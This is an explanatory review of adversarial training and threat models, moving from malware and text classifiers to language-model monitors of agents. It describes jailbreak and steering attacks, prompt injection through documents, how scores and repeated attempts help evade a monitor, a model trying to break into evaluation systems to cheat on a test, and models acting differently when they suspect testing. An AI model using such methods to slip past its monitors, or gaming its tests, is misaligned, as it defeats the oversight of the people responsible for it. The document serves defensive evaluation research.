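| Botnet traffic (Virut), FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples gave botnet detectors full protection, text classifiers some and malware detectors almost none. Training on TextFooler examples also helped against PWWS. It raised robust accuracy on tweets from 18.45% to 44.95%, while training on misspellings raised it to 28.01%. Even the best hardened text classifier got more than half of the attacked sentences wrong.

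The researchers checked how realistic each attack was. For text, they ran the successful adversarial sentences through an automatic proofreader, which filtered out 87.4% of the misspelled ones and 7.31% of TextFooler's. For the other two fields, they wrote down rules that any real input must satisfy. In network data, for example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of PGD's examples satisfied these rules in either field, and all of FENCE's and AIMED's did.

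These checks vary in strength. A proofreader can check a sentence's spelling but not whether it has kept its meaning. In the paper's example, TextFooler turns "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy", which has no spelling mistakes but is no longer clearly a complaint. Anyone can submit a misspelled sentence, so misspelling makes an input unrealistic only if something corrects the spelling before the sentence reaches the classifier.

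The perfect botnet scores also warrant some caution. FENCE produces feature vectors, not traffic, although its design should let an attacker convert them. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no botnet attack that alters the traffic itself. On the Rbot data, the detector was fully robust to the attack but poor at telling botnets from normal traffic, with an AUROC of 63.52% both before and after hardening with PGD.

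The malware experiment also included MoEvA2, an attack between the two extremes. It works in the feature space, but its examples must satisfy written constraints, and all of them passed the same checks as AIMED's. Hardening on these examples gave a robust accuracy of 75.75%, slightly lower than with no hardening. A working program must satisfy the constraints, but satisfying them is far from enough to ensure that a program works.

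### Why unrealistic examples sometimes help

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how each attack moves an input through the classifier's feature space, which for text was the classifier's last internal layer. They compared the direction and size of the movement and the features that changed.

They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The unrealistic and realistic attacks had a similarity of about 0.9 for text and between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, but only 0.39 for malware. To compare sizes across fields, they divided the distance an attack moved an input by the distance from that input to the nearest correctly classified example in the attacker's target class. On this scale, the misspellings moved film reviews by 0.90 on average and TextFooler moved them by 0.84. PGD moved malware by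 0.02, while AIMED moved it by 42.26.

The features that each attack changed follow a similar pattern. Both botnet attacks relied mainly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a detector that learned to resist one attack had largely learned to resist the other. In the malware data, PGD changed almost all of the 24,222 features slightly, while MoEvA2 changed only the byte-frequency features. AIMED also changed hundreds of features related to the system functions that a program imports, including 266 that it changed in every example.

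This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them, and it is based on only three fields. Direction and size can't be the full explanation, because both matched closely for text, where unrealistic examples gave only partial protection. The paper adds that TextFooler's sentences were more spread out than the misspelled ones and so covered areas the misspelled ones didn't. On the Neris botnet data, the two attacks differed about fourfold in size, but protection was still complete.

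The average of 42.26 for AIMED is also doubtful. The paper's table lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. Distances can't be negative, so a sample of a few thousand can't have an average that small and a standard deviation that large. If the two standard deviations have been swapped, a few extreme programs account for most of AIMED's average.

Producing four times as many unrealistic examples did not improve the malware detector's robust accuracy or bring the text classifiers closer to the results with TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't improve robustness on a small scale, they never will.

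Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that the task alone doesn't determine whether feature-space hardening works. They hardened many Android malware detectors on feature-space attacks and tested them against two working attacks. The results depended on the data, the features, the type of classifier and the training settings. Of 20 neural networks that used DREBIN's features and differed only in how many features the training attack could change, 12 reached a robust accuracy above 50% against one of the working attacks. With a smaller set of features, 18 did. So feature-space hardening can work for Android malware, although Berger and colleagues had mostly found it weak there.

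Hardening could also reduce a detector's performance. Training a linear detector with DREBIN's features on PGD examples with up to 100 changed features lowered its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, from 86.1% to 72.6%. Bostani and colleagues found that realizable training examples were important for keeping performance on ordinary apps, especially for linear detectors.

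Their figures include a correction that many studies leave out. A limit on how many features the attacker may change makes any detector look more robust, hardened or not, and hardening should get no credit for this. They calculate the robustness due to training as

R_AT = R_h − (R_v1 − R_v2),

where R_h is the hardened detector's robust accuracy against the limited attack, R_v1 is the original detector's against the same attack, and R_v2 is the original detector's against the attack without a limit. Suppose the original detector catches 10% of unlimited attacks and 40% of limited ones, and the hardened detector catches 70% of limited ones. The limit accounts for 30 points, which leaves 40% for training.

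### Hardening with feasible changes

If unrealistic examples are unreliable, one alternative is to train only on changes an attacker could make. Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy (2021) did this in *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings* for a classifier that reads the names of the files a program opens or creates. Training on realistic altered names made it significantly more robust than training on altered internal representations of the names. Altering representations takes fewer resources and is still done for text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a monitor hardened by perturbing its input representations.

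The contrast was sharper for a model from a commercial antivirus product. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it touched and the commands it ran. They judged it feasible for an attacker to add entries of any kind to a report and replace most kinds, but not to remove any. They then trained an attacker to choose among the feasible changes, retrained the classifier on the resulting reports, and repeated this 15 times. For the final test, they trained a new attacker from scratch.

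With up to 1,000 changes per report, attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the original classifier and 72.2% after standard gradient-based hardening, which therefore had almost no effect. After hardening with feasible changes, the success rate was 0%. With up to 2,000 changes, the rates were 80.2%, 71.8% and 1.6%, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary reports stayed at about 99% throughout.

But Tsingenopoulos and colleagues altered the reports, not the programs. Building and running a new program for every change would have taken about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. They argue that a defender needs only the features that a realistic change would produce, and they confirmed by hand, on a few programs, that such changes were possible and did not damage the programs. They also prove that a classifier's robustness to a list of changes equals the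 failure rate of the best possible attacker using that list. A trained attacker may fall short of the best possible one, so 0% is an estimate. It also applies only to changes on the list, which was the same for hardening and testing.

### When attackers gain new capabilities

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, tested what happens when the list grows. REPLICANT is a trained attacker for Android malware. Its capabilities, like those of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, are pieces of code from benign apps that it can add to a malicious one. The researchers hardened seven detectors on each of the two attacks for 15 rounds, then tested them against both, giving the attacker full access to the detector.

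Both attacks drew on the same pieces of code, but hardening on them gave very different results. After hardening on REPLICANT, the average attack success rate was 9.9% for REPLICANT and 16.3% for the older attack. After hardening on the older attack, it was 62.4% for REPLICANT and 35.6% for the older attack. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to REPLICANT's greater variety. The older attack always takes the piece of code that lowers the score most, so it keeps returning to a small number of pieces, whereas REPLICANT tries many combinations while it is learning. This agrees with the PDF results, where realistic examples from a single search also left detectors open to other attacks. Hardening on REPLICANT lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4% to 74.8%, compared with 77.3% after hardening on the older attack.

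To test the detectors against new attacker capabilities, which the paper calls capability drift, McFadden and colleagues hardened them using only half of the pieces of code. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded only 8.7% of the time against detectors hardened on REPLICANT. The researchers then gave the attackers the remaining pieces in steps of 10% of the total. Once REPLICANT had all of them, it succeeded 91.3% of the time. Against detectors hardened on the older attack, the success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

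The attacker still only added benign code to malware, and the new pieces of code were the same kind as the old ones. A detector that had seemed robust to that kind of attack was robust only to the pieces it had seen in training.

McFadden and colleagues got these percentages by running the attacks in the feature space, using effects they had computed in advance for each piece of code. Scano and colleagues found that such predictions can miss many side effects, so the true success rates could be higher or lower. The rise from 8.7% to 91.3% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because both were obtained the same way.

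Routine updates can also weaken a hardened detector. Malware changes over time, so McFadden and colleagues retrained the detectors every month on 400 recent apps. This made the hardened detectors much better at catching new malware, but the average success rate of an attacker with a fixed strategy and full access rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When the researchers added new adversarial examples to each update, the rate was 0.6%. An attacker trained against the updated detectors might succeed more often.

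## Which of these constraints apply to language-model monitors?

The malware experiments all started from an existing malicious program and a limited list of changes an attacker could make to it. An attacker trying to get a request past a prompt filter has more freedom, since they can throw away the first wording and write another. The four constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues set out still apply to text and to agents' actions, but each means something different there, and plausibility often doesn't limit the attacker at all.

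### The four constraints for text and actions

For a language-model monitor, the available transformations are all the inputs the attacker can get it to read. For a prompt filter on a public chatbot, that is any string within the length limit. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, point out that a test may instead let the attacker control only part of the prompt or change only a fixed number of tokens. Even then, an attacker who may choose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 possibilities.

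Attackers are more constrained against other monitors. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually controls a web page or an email that an agent reads, but not the user's messages. An output filter reads text that the main model wrote, so a tester who fools the filter with an answer the tester wrote must still show that some prompt makes the model produce it. When a monitor checks an agent's actions, the attacker is limited to actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. The Claude Code classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a test that fools the classifier with a persuasive explanation would not apply to that product.

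For prompts, the requirement to preserve semantics becomes a requirement that the payload still works, meaning that the model still gives the harmful answer. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) therefore treats prompts as triggers for harmful answers, not as inputs whose meaning must stay the same. A prompt that reads quite differently from the first attempt is a valid attack if it gets the harmful answer, but keeping the original meaning isn't enough if the model refuses. So a test of a prompt filter also needs to include the main model and any output filter that the answer would have to pass.

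An agent's actions are closer to malware in that their payload is an effect, such as a deleted file or an email sent to the wrong person. A tester can run the action in a sandbox and look for that effect.

An adversarial prompt needs to look plausible only if a person or an automatic check would notice something odd. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that automated searches for adversarial text typically produce gibberish. If nobody reads or filters the prompts, gibberish that works is as useful to an attacker as fluent English. It fails if the company filters prompts by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, or if staff review a sample of conversations. Scano and colleagues had argued much the same about malware.

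Preprocessing is everything done to the text before the monitor receives it. The software may normalise the text, for example by replacing different encodings of the same character with one standard form. It may also truncate long inputs, and it has to convert the text into tokens. An attack that normalisation would undo doesn't count against a system that normalises, and a test that skips truncation gives the monitor text it would never receive in use.

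Chat models add one more such step, in which the developer's software places each message inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking. Users can't switch this off. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier evaluations used the template when testing safety but not when testing usefulness. This hid a problem with R2D2, a chat model trained to resist text attacks. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 scored 56.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that researchers normally run without the template, and that a comparable model without the training scored 56.2%. But R2D2 answered only 30% of 40 simple, harmless requests, while the other model answered all of them.

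### Strings, tokens, embeddings and activations

In a monitor built on a language model, a tokenizer splits the input string into tokens and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then maps each number to a vector, called the token's embedding. The model's layers turn these embeddings into activations, which at each position depend on that token and the ones before it.

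At every step after the first, a tester can set values that no user could produce. Suppose a vocabulary contains "un", "happy" and "unhappy", and the tokenizer always encodes the whole word as the single token. The model then never receives the sequence "un", "happy" from a user, but a tester who works directly with tokens could try it. The problem is much bigger with embeddings, because the table has only one vector per token. If the table contains only the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), changing the first to (0.3, 0.2) gives a vector that matches no token.

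Editing embeddings or activations is therefore a kind of feature-space attack, though the mapping from objects to features is different. Pierazzi and colleagues note that a feature mapping is usually neither injective nor surjective, so several objects can share a feature vector and some vectors correspond to no object. For language models, an earlier proof showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, which rules out the first problem. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) build on it in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proving that almost surely no prompt produces the activations that result from one common way of editing them.

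The edit they study is steering, in which somebody adds a fixed vector v to the activations at every position to change the model's behaviour. With F for the model's normal computation, the steered activation at position i is

r̃_i = F(r̃_<i, s_i) + λv,

where s_i is the current token, r̃_<i stands for the earlier steered activations and λ sets the strength. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them. Mishra and colleagues prove that the probability of this is zero, given random initial weights and ordinary training. If somebody chooses v so that the activations match those of another prompt at one token, they almost surely differ at the next.

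The researchers also tested this on three small models with 20 prompts. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations succeeded on all the natural activations but failed at the first token on all the steered ones. When they converted the steered activations into text by replacing each with the nearest one that a token could produce, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if nobody had steered it.

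The theorem covers only exact matches, and an attacker doesn't need one. A probe passes every activation that scores below its threshold, and a prompt might produce such an activation without reproducing any particular edit. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. They also stress that text attacks can succeed by other means, and found that as one known kind of prompt became better at overcoming refusals, its activations moved further from the steered ones. The theorem is therefore not evidence that prompt attacks will fail, though a successful edit is also not evidence that a prompt can do the same.

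One of their experiments shows that text attacks and steering can give very different results. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a simple text attack succeeded on 92.8% of 572 harmful requests, and steering succeeded on 99.0%. They repeated the test on a version of the model hardened with the method from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), which perturbs activations during training. The text attack never succeeded on this version, but steering still succeeded on 91.0% of requests.

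### Who can edit the numbers

Whether the 91.0% matters depends on who controls the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its embeddings and activations. Schwinn and colleagues did this in 2023 with a chat version of Llama 2 and got it to begin a compliant reply to every harmful request in a benchmark. They add that such edits don't carry over to models behind a text-only interface, partly because each model has its own embeddings.

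A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out a separate monitor, so they have no reason to edit its activations. The monitors worth attacking mostly run on a company's servers, where an attacker can't edit activations. The attacker may still know the monitor's weights, for instance if the company uses a public model as its filter, and can use them to search for text that evades it. But even full knowledge of the weights doesn't make edited activations realistic. The attacker in the Android experiment also knew everything about the detector but could only submit apps.

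A monitor that accepts images is an intermediate case, since an attacker can set the pixels but not the activations.

The position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) describes attacks on a model's internal representations as mostly useful for development, since they require access to the model's internals and so may be unrealistic as threats. In development, they have mainly been used to harden models.

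### Does hardening on embeddings protect against text attacks?

Xhonneux and colleagues' method perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request. For a request with tokens v_1 to v_n, the model receives

E(v_1) + δ_1, …, E(v_n) + δ_n, with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every i,

where E(v_i) is the embedding of token v_i and ε limits the size of each change. The training software looks for the changes that make a harmful answer most likely, trains the model to refuse anyway, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

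This set of changes includes many inputs that no string can produce. It also leaves out many that strings can produce, because a text attack can add words but the number of vectors stays at n. The guarantee from Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem therefore doesn't apply, and only experiments can show whether the training helps against text attacks.

Perturbing embeddings is attractive because it is fast. Producing one adversarial example takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues used perturbed embeddings to harden five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, then tested them with three automated text attacks, using 40 harmful requests. On average, the models became considerably more robust. PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts for another, succeeded 10% of the time against the hardened Zephyr model, compared with 40%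 when the model was trained with R2D2. PAIR still often succeeded against two of the other models, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning without the perturbations did not improve robustness, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack, and suggests embedding attacks as a substitute when evaluating robustness because they take less compute. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma, and it involves only one text attack.

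Even in the same paper, the hardened models sometimes refused a command but complied with the same request when it was worded politely. Nearly all the training requests were commands, and perturbing their embeddings had not prepared the models for different wording.

*MixAT* tested this kind of hardening against more attacks, again with 40 requests. It counted a request as broken if the plain request or any of six text attacks got a harmful answer. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model still answered.

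| Training examples | Zephyr-7B, requests broken | Llama3-8B, requests broken | Llama3-8B, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 70% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewritten text | 77.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Both, used separately | 22.5% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Rewritten text with perturbed embeddings | 15% | 25% | 40.0% |

Hardening on embeddings alone did little to protect Llama3-8B by this measure, and the hardened model refused about half of the harmless requests. The hardening did work well against some individual attacks. For example, the attack that Xhonneux and colleagues used for their correlation succeeded on only 7.5% of requests. But an attacker who can try several methods needs only one that works, and PAIR succeeded on 70%.

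Rewritten text alone did somewhat better than perturbed embeddings on Llama3-8B and somewhat worse on Zephyr-7B, but at least 70% of requests were still broken on both models. Combining the two produced the large improvement, probably because rewriting adds new sentences to the training data and perturbation covers the embeddings near each one. Generating the adversarial examples during training also helped. Generating them all beforehand against the original model raised the share of broken requests on Llama3-8B from 25% to 52.5%.

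Hu and colleagues then found attacks that the combination had missed. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to write natural-sounding prompts that would fit a given harmful answer. These prompts worked for 88 of 100 harmful goals against a Llama3-8B hardened on embeddings, while the text attack used in Xhonneux and colleagues' correlation worked for only 4. They worked for 77 against a model trained with a version of *MixAT*'s method.

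Adding such prompts to the training and perturbing their embeddings reduced the share of goals that at least one attack achieved to 36%, compared with 88% without the perturbation. The 36% is probably too low, because the training prompts came from the same method as the strongest test attack, much as the PDF detectors hardened on EvadeML did best against EvadeML. It also mattered whether the training examples were working attacks. When Hu and colleagues trained on the generated prompts that worked best, robustness to new prompts of this kind was 78%, compared with 39% when they trained on those that worked worst.

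Theory offers some support for adversarial training on embeddings. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. They prove an upper limit on the error under input attacks, and this limit falls as training allows larger perturbations in the embedding space. This explains how protection can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but a result about linear regression doesn't let us predict how much protection a chat model gets. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result that training on adversarial text of one length can protect against adversarial text that is quadratically longer.

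All these experiments hardened models to refuse requests. A monitor has the simpler task of producing a score, so the percentages don't transfer. But in these experiments, as with PDF and Android detectors, unrealistic examples helped, sometimes a lot, mainly against attacks similar to the ones they covered, so this pattern probably holds for monitors too.

### Where the malware analogy weakens

Robustness figures for malware detectors are based on the assumption that each attack is a modified version of an original program. A text attack may have no original, because an attacker who wants a particular answer can write a new prompt for it. In that case, it is natural for a test to count how many goals the attacker achieved, using any wording.

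Without an original, there is also no obvious limit on how much an attacker may change. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers allowed only small changes as a rough way of keeping the content the same. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the classifier's answer, but the new answer is correct. A harmful answer from a chatbot, by contrast, is harmful whatever the prompt was. How much the wording changes is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Removing "not" from "do not delete the backups" reverses the instruction, while two requests for the same recipe may share almost no words.

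A monitor test still needs a constraint that rules out trivial successes, because an attacker with complete freedom can always get past a prompt filter by asking for something harmless. For text, the test has to require that the input carry the payload, rather than that it stay a small distance from an original, as image tests did.

Checking that an adversarial input is still harmful is more difficult for language models than for malware. A sandbox can show that a program still encrypts files, but no set of tests covers everything that a text might mean or be used for. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that people without expertise struggle to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. An attacker can also split a harmful request into harmless questions, so the payload may not be in any single input. And some harmful outputs give the attacker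 nothing new, such as when a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it.

Hidden changes to images proved very hard to detect, but Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues note that filters on the inputs and outputs of language models have achieved strong results. The attacker can word the prompt freely, but the answer has to contain the useful information in some form, so its content is a little like the conserved features of a malicious PDF. The constraint is weaker than in the PDF case, because attackers in Cunningham and colleagues' tests could have the model disguise the names of chemicals.

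### The case against tight constraints

Some researchers conclude that a test of a language model should restrict the attacker as little as possible. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence designed for a narrower threat model is more likely to fail when that threat model is relaxed. Their example was a defence with a mathematical guarantee that held as long as the attacker's prompt contained an instruction that a classifier could identify as harmful. In less than a day, they found a prompt that the classifier did not flag but that still got a harmful answer. This was a single demonstration, not a full evaluation, but it showed that the guarantee depended on an assumption that attackers could violate.

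The 2025 position paper gives the opposing argument more weight. In image research, limiting the size of changes made results comparable and proofs possible. Schwinn and colleagues want similarly narrow, measurable problems for language models, and Rando and colleagues doubt that the field can solve vague problems if it can't solve well-defined ones. Both groups acknowledge the objection that such problems may draw attention away from real attacks. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when the colours or the weather in the picture changed. People, not automated attacks, discovered that simple rewordings could get past many chatbots' refusals.

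Much of this disagreement concerns limits on how far an input may differ from the original, such as a maximum number of changed tokens. Testers choose these limits, and real attackers have no reason to respect them, so a monitor that passes the test may still fail in use. But every attacker must submit actual text through an actual channel and achieve something harmful with it, however loosely the tester defines the threat.

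## What should the threat model for a monitor test specify?

What an attacker can submit to a monitor, and through which channel, depends on who the attacker is. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false. If a company says only that its monitor resists attack, a critic can point out that someone could break into the server and change the monitor's weights, and the company can dismiss any real evasion as something it never promised to stop.

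It helps to specify eight things in the threat model for a monitor: the attacker's identity, goal, channel, knowledge of the monitor, feedback from it, number of attempts, and budget, and the consequences of getting caught.

### The eight entries

The attacker's identity largely determines the other entries. A teenager and a criminal group with the same chat access have different budgets and different things to lose. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that developers name the threat actors they are considering and state any assumptions about them. The entry should also specify whether the AI system itself counts as an attacker. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring should catch an AI system's mistakes as well as its unauthorised actions. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake isn't trying to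 evade the monitor, so a test made up of such cases measures detection without an adversary.

The attacker's goal determines the payload. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mentions a distinction from spam research between a spammer who wants to get any message through a filter and one who needs to get a particular message through. Similarly, one attacker may accept any offensive answer from a chatbot, while another needs working instructions for a specific task. The same monitor will look weaker against the first attacker, who has many more valid attacks to choose from.

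The channel entry lists which parts of the monitor's input the attacker can write and which come from someone else. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on language-model systems and defences against them, treats the origin of the prompt as a design choice that affects a system's security.

This entry should also specify what the attacker may send. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases. In the first, the attacker may only change a given original in ways that nobody could notice. In the second, the attacker may make any change that preserves the original's content. In the third, the input may be anything that looks genuine; in the fourth, anything that carries the payload; and in the fifth, anything at all. They put malware and spam in the fourth case, and most attacks on prompt filters belong there too. Most image research roughly assumed the first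 case, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes and found no convincing example.

The threat model should specify what the attacker knows about the monitor and what feedback they get from each attempt. Their knowledge can range from not knowing that the monitor exists to having its weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) combines knowledge and feedback into three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's weights and can observe its internal states. At the middle level, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the model's scores or probabilities. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output. Scores make it much easier to search for an input that evades the monitor, because a drop in the suspicion score from 0.9 to 0.8 shows that a change helped,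 even though the monitor still flags the input.

Some systems reveal even less to an attacker. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied how machine learning is used and attacked in practice. In one of their cases, Facebook's spam detection system, the decision draws on several layers and doesn't come instantly, so an attacker can't simply send a message and read off the classifier's verdict.

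The number of attempts can matter more than the quality of any one of them. If a monitor has a 2% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker with 50 attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once. Some automated attacks need far more attempts. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known search method, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens. An attacker could feasibly run that many queries on a downloaded model, but a company would probably notice them on its own service.

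An attacker's budget includes computation, money and their own time. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Counting only queries would make the winning attack look easier, though it may have taken more work. Apruzzese and colleagues also found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of them gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

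Penalties for getting caught can reduce the number of attempts. If the company in the example above closes an account after three flagged attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 64% to about 6% per account. The threat model must then specify how easily the attacker can open another account. Gilmer and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume few queries when a website might ban a user after the first forbidden upload. But a few queries can be enough. When they attacked what was then the most robust classifier of handwritten digits by drawing a line across each image at a random angle, the median number of queries before it made an error was six.

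An attacker who gets caught can also lose the use of their method, because the company can train the monitor on the attacks it has seen. A threat model should therefore specify whether the monitor stays fixed during the attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to commit to a method first.

### One monitor and three attackers

According to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, it is now common to have a language model monitor an agent by reviewing its actions, its written reasoning or both. Suppose a company offers an office assistant that reads a user's documents, writes code and sends emails. A monitor reads the user's messages, the documents the agent has opened, the agent's reasoning and each action it proposes, and can block the action. Three attackers might want to get something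 past this monitor:

| Entry | User seeking forbidden help | Third party who controls one document | The monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have the agent write malware | Have the agent email the user's files to a stranger | Take an action that nobody authorised |
| Channel | The user's messages and uploaded documents | The text of that document | The agent's reasoning and actions |
| Knowledge of the monitor | Public information and past experience | Public information, and experience if the product is on sale | Whatever its training data and instructions contain |
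| Feedback | Every answer and refusal | Often only whether the files arrive | Whether the action goes ahead |
| Attempts | Many, until the company closes the account | One per document, though many people may open it | Potentially many across all its tasks |
| Budget | The user's own time and money | Anything from an hour's work to a criminal group's funds | The computation and tools that its tasks provide |
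| If caught | Loses the account | May stay anonymous | The company may stop, investigate or retrain it |

If the attacker is the user, a realistic test input can contain any user messages and uploads, but the agent must have produced the reasoning and actions in response to them.

When the attacker is a third party, the user's messages have to be ordinary ones, such as a request to summarise a report. An attack that depends on an odd request from the user is not valid, even if it works. The tester can vary only the report, and the user must have some reason to open it. If the user is likely to read the report, the attack may also need to look genuine, as in the third of Gilmer and colleagues' cases. The third party may be able to buy the product and practise on it, in which case the small amount of feedback in the table applies only to the final attempt.

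When the monitored model is the attacker, the messages and documents are all genuine, and only the model's reasoning and actions can be adversarial. The tester has to use actions that the agent's permissions allow and that the model is capable of choosing. In one real case, a model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems to cheat on a test that a configuration error had made impossible to complete, which set off a security alert. Models may also suspect that they are being tested, a problem for oversight covered in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

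The user can upload the same document a third party can, so the user controls every input the third party does. But a monitor that withstands attacks from the user may still fail against the third party, because the two have different goals. Malware is harmful whoever asks for it, while emailing files to somebody is an ordinary task that is harmful only when the user didn't want it. A test that lets the tester rewrite everything the monitor reads doesn't represent any of the three adversaries.

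### Should a test assume the worst?

Researchers disagree about how much a test should limit the attacker's knowledge and resources. Many security researchers follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small amount of information secret, like a cryptographic key, but only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A classifier's weights hardly meet the first condition, because replacing them means training a new classifier.

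An attacker with full knowledge can do everything that an attacker with partial knowledge can, so robustness to the first implies robustness to the second, but not the other way round. Looking for the worst case also reveals rare failures that ordinary testing would miss. In Carlini and colleagues' example, a system fails once in a billion random inputs, so a test with a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searching for the failure may find it much sooner.

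Nasr and colleagues apply similar reasoning to computing power. They assumed a large supply of it when they attacked 12 published defences for language models, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much computation it would take to break. They got past all 12. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography. But they don't consider a defence secure if somebody could break it by running a cluster of GPUs for 24 hours.

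The practical side of the dispute concerns what attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any involved gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change a classifier's score. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

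This evidence is incomplete because the pages came from cases where the detector was uncertain. They would not include a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless, which is the result a skilled attacker would want. Incident databases also contain only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove real attackers don't compute gradients.

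Their economic argument doesn't depend on that proof, however. A real attacker takes the easiest route to the goal, which may not involve fooling the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign always works and takes less skill than subtly altering it so that a self-driving car misreads it. A defender with limited money should therefore deal with likely attacks first, and a defence that stops only attackers with little knowledge can still be worth having. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument for detectors of network intrusions, which outsiders can't inspect and aren't meant to query. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks in that field take a lot of resources and achieve little.

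Attacks through queries may also be harder in practice than published results suggest. Studies of image classifiers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that such attacks worked less well against commercial cloud services, and attributes this to common mistakes in the research. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could still try random changes and keep the best, though this takes more guesses.

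The argument about gradients matters less for language-model monitors than it did for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks on text as unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on the wording. They also note that human experts routinely do better than automated attacks. The strongest testers of these systems often don't compute gradients, and real attackers may not either. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many attempts, how much computing power and how much skill to assume an attacker has.

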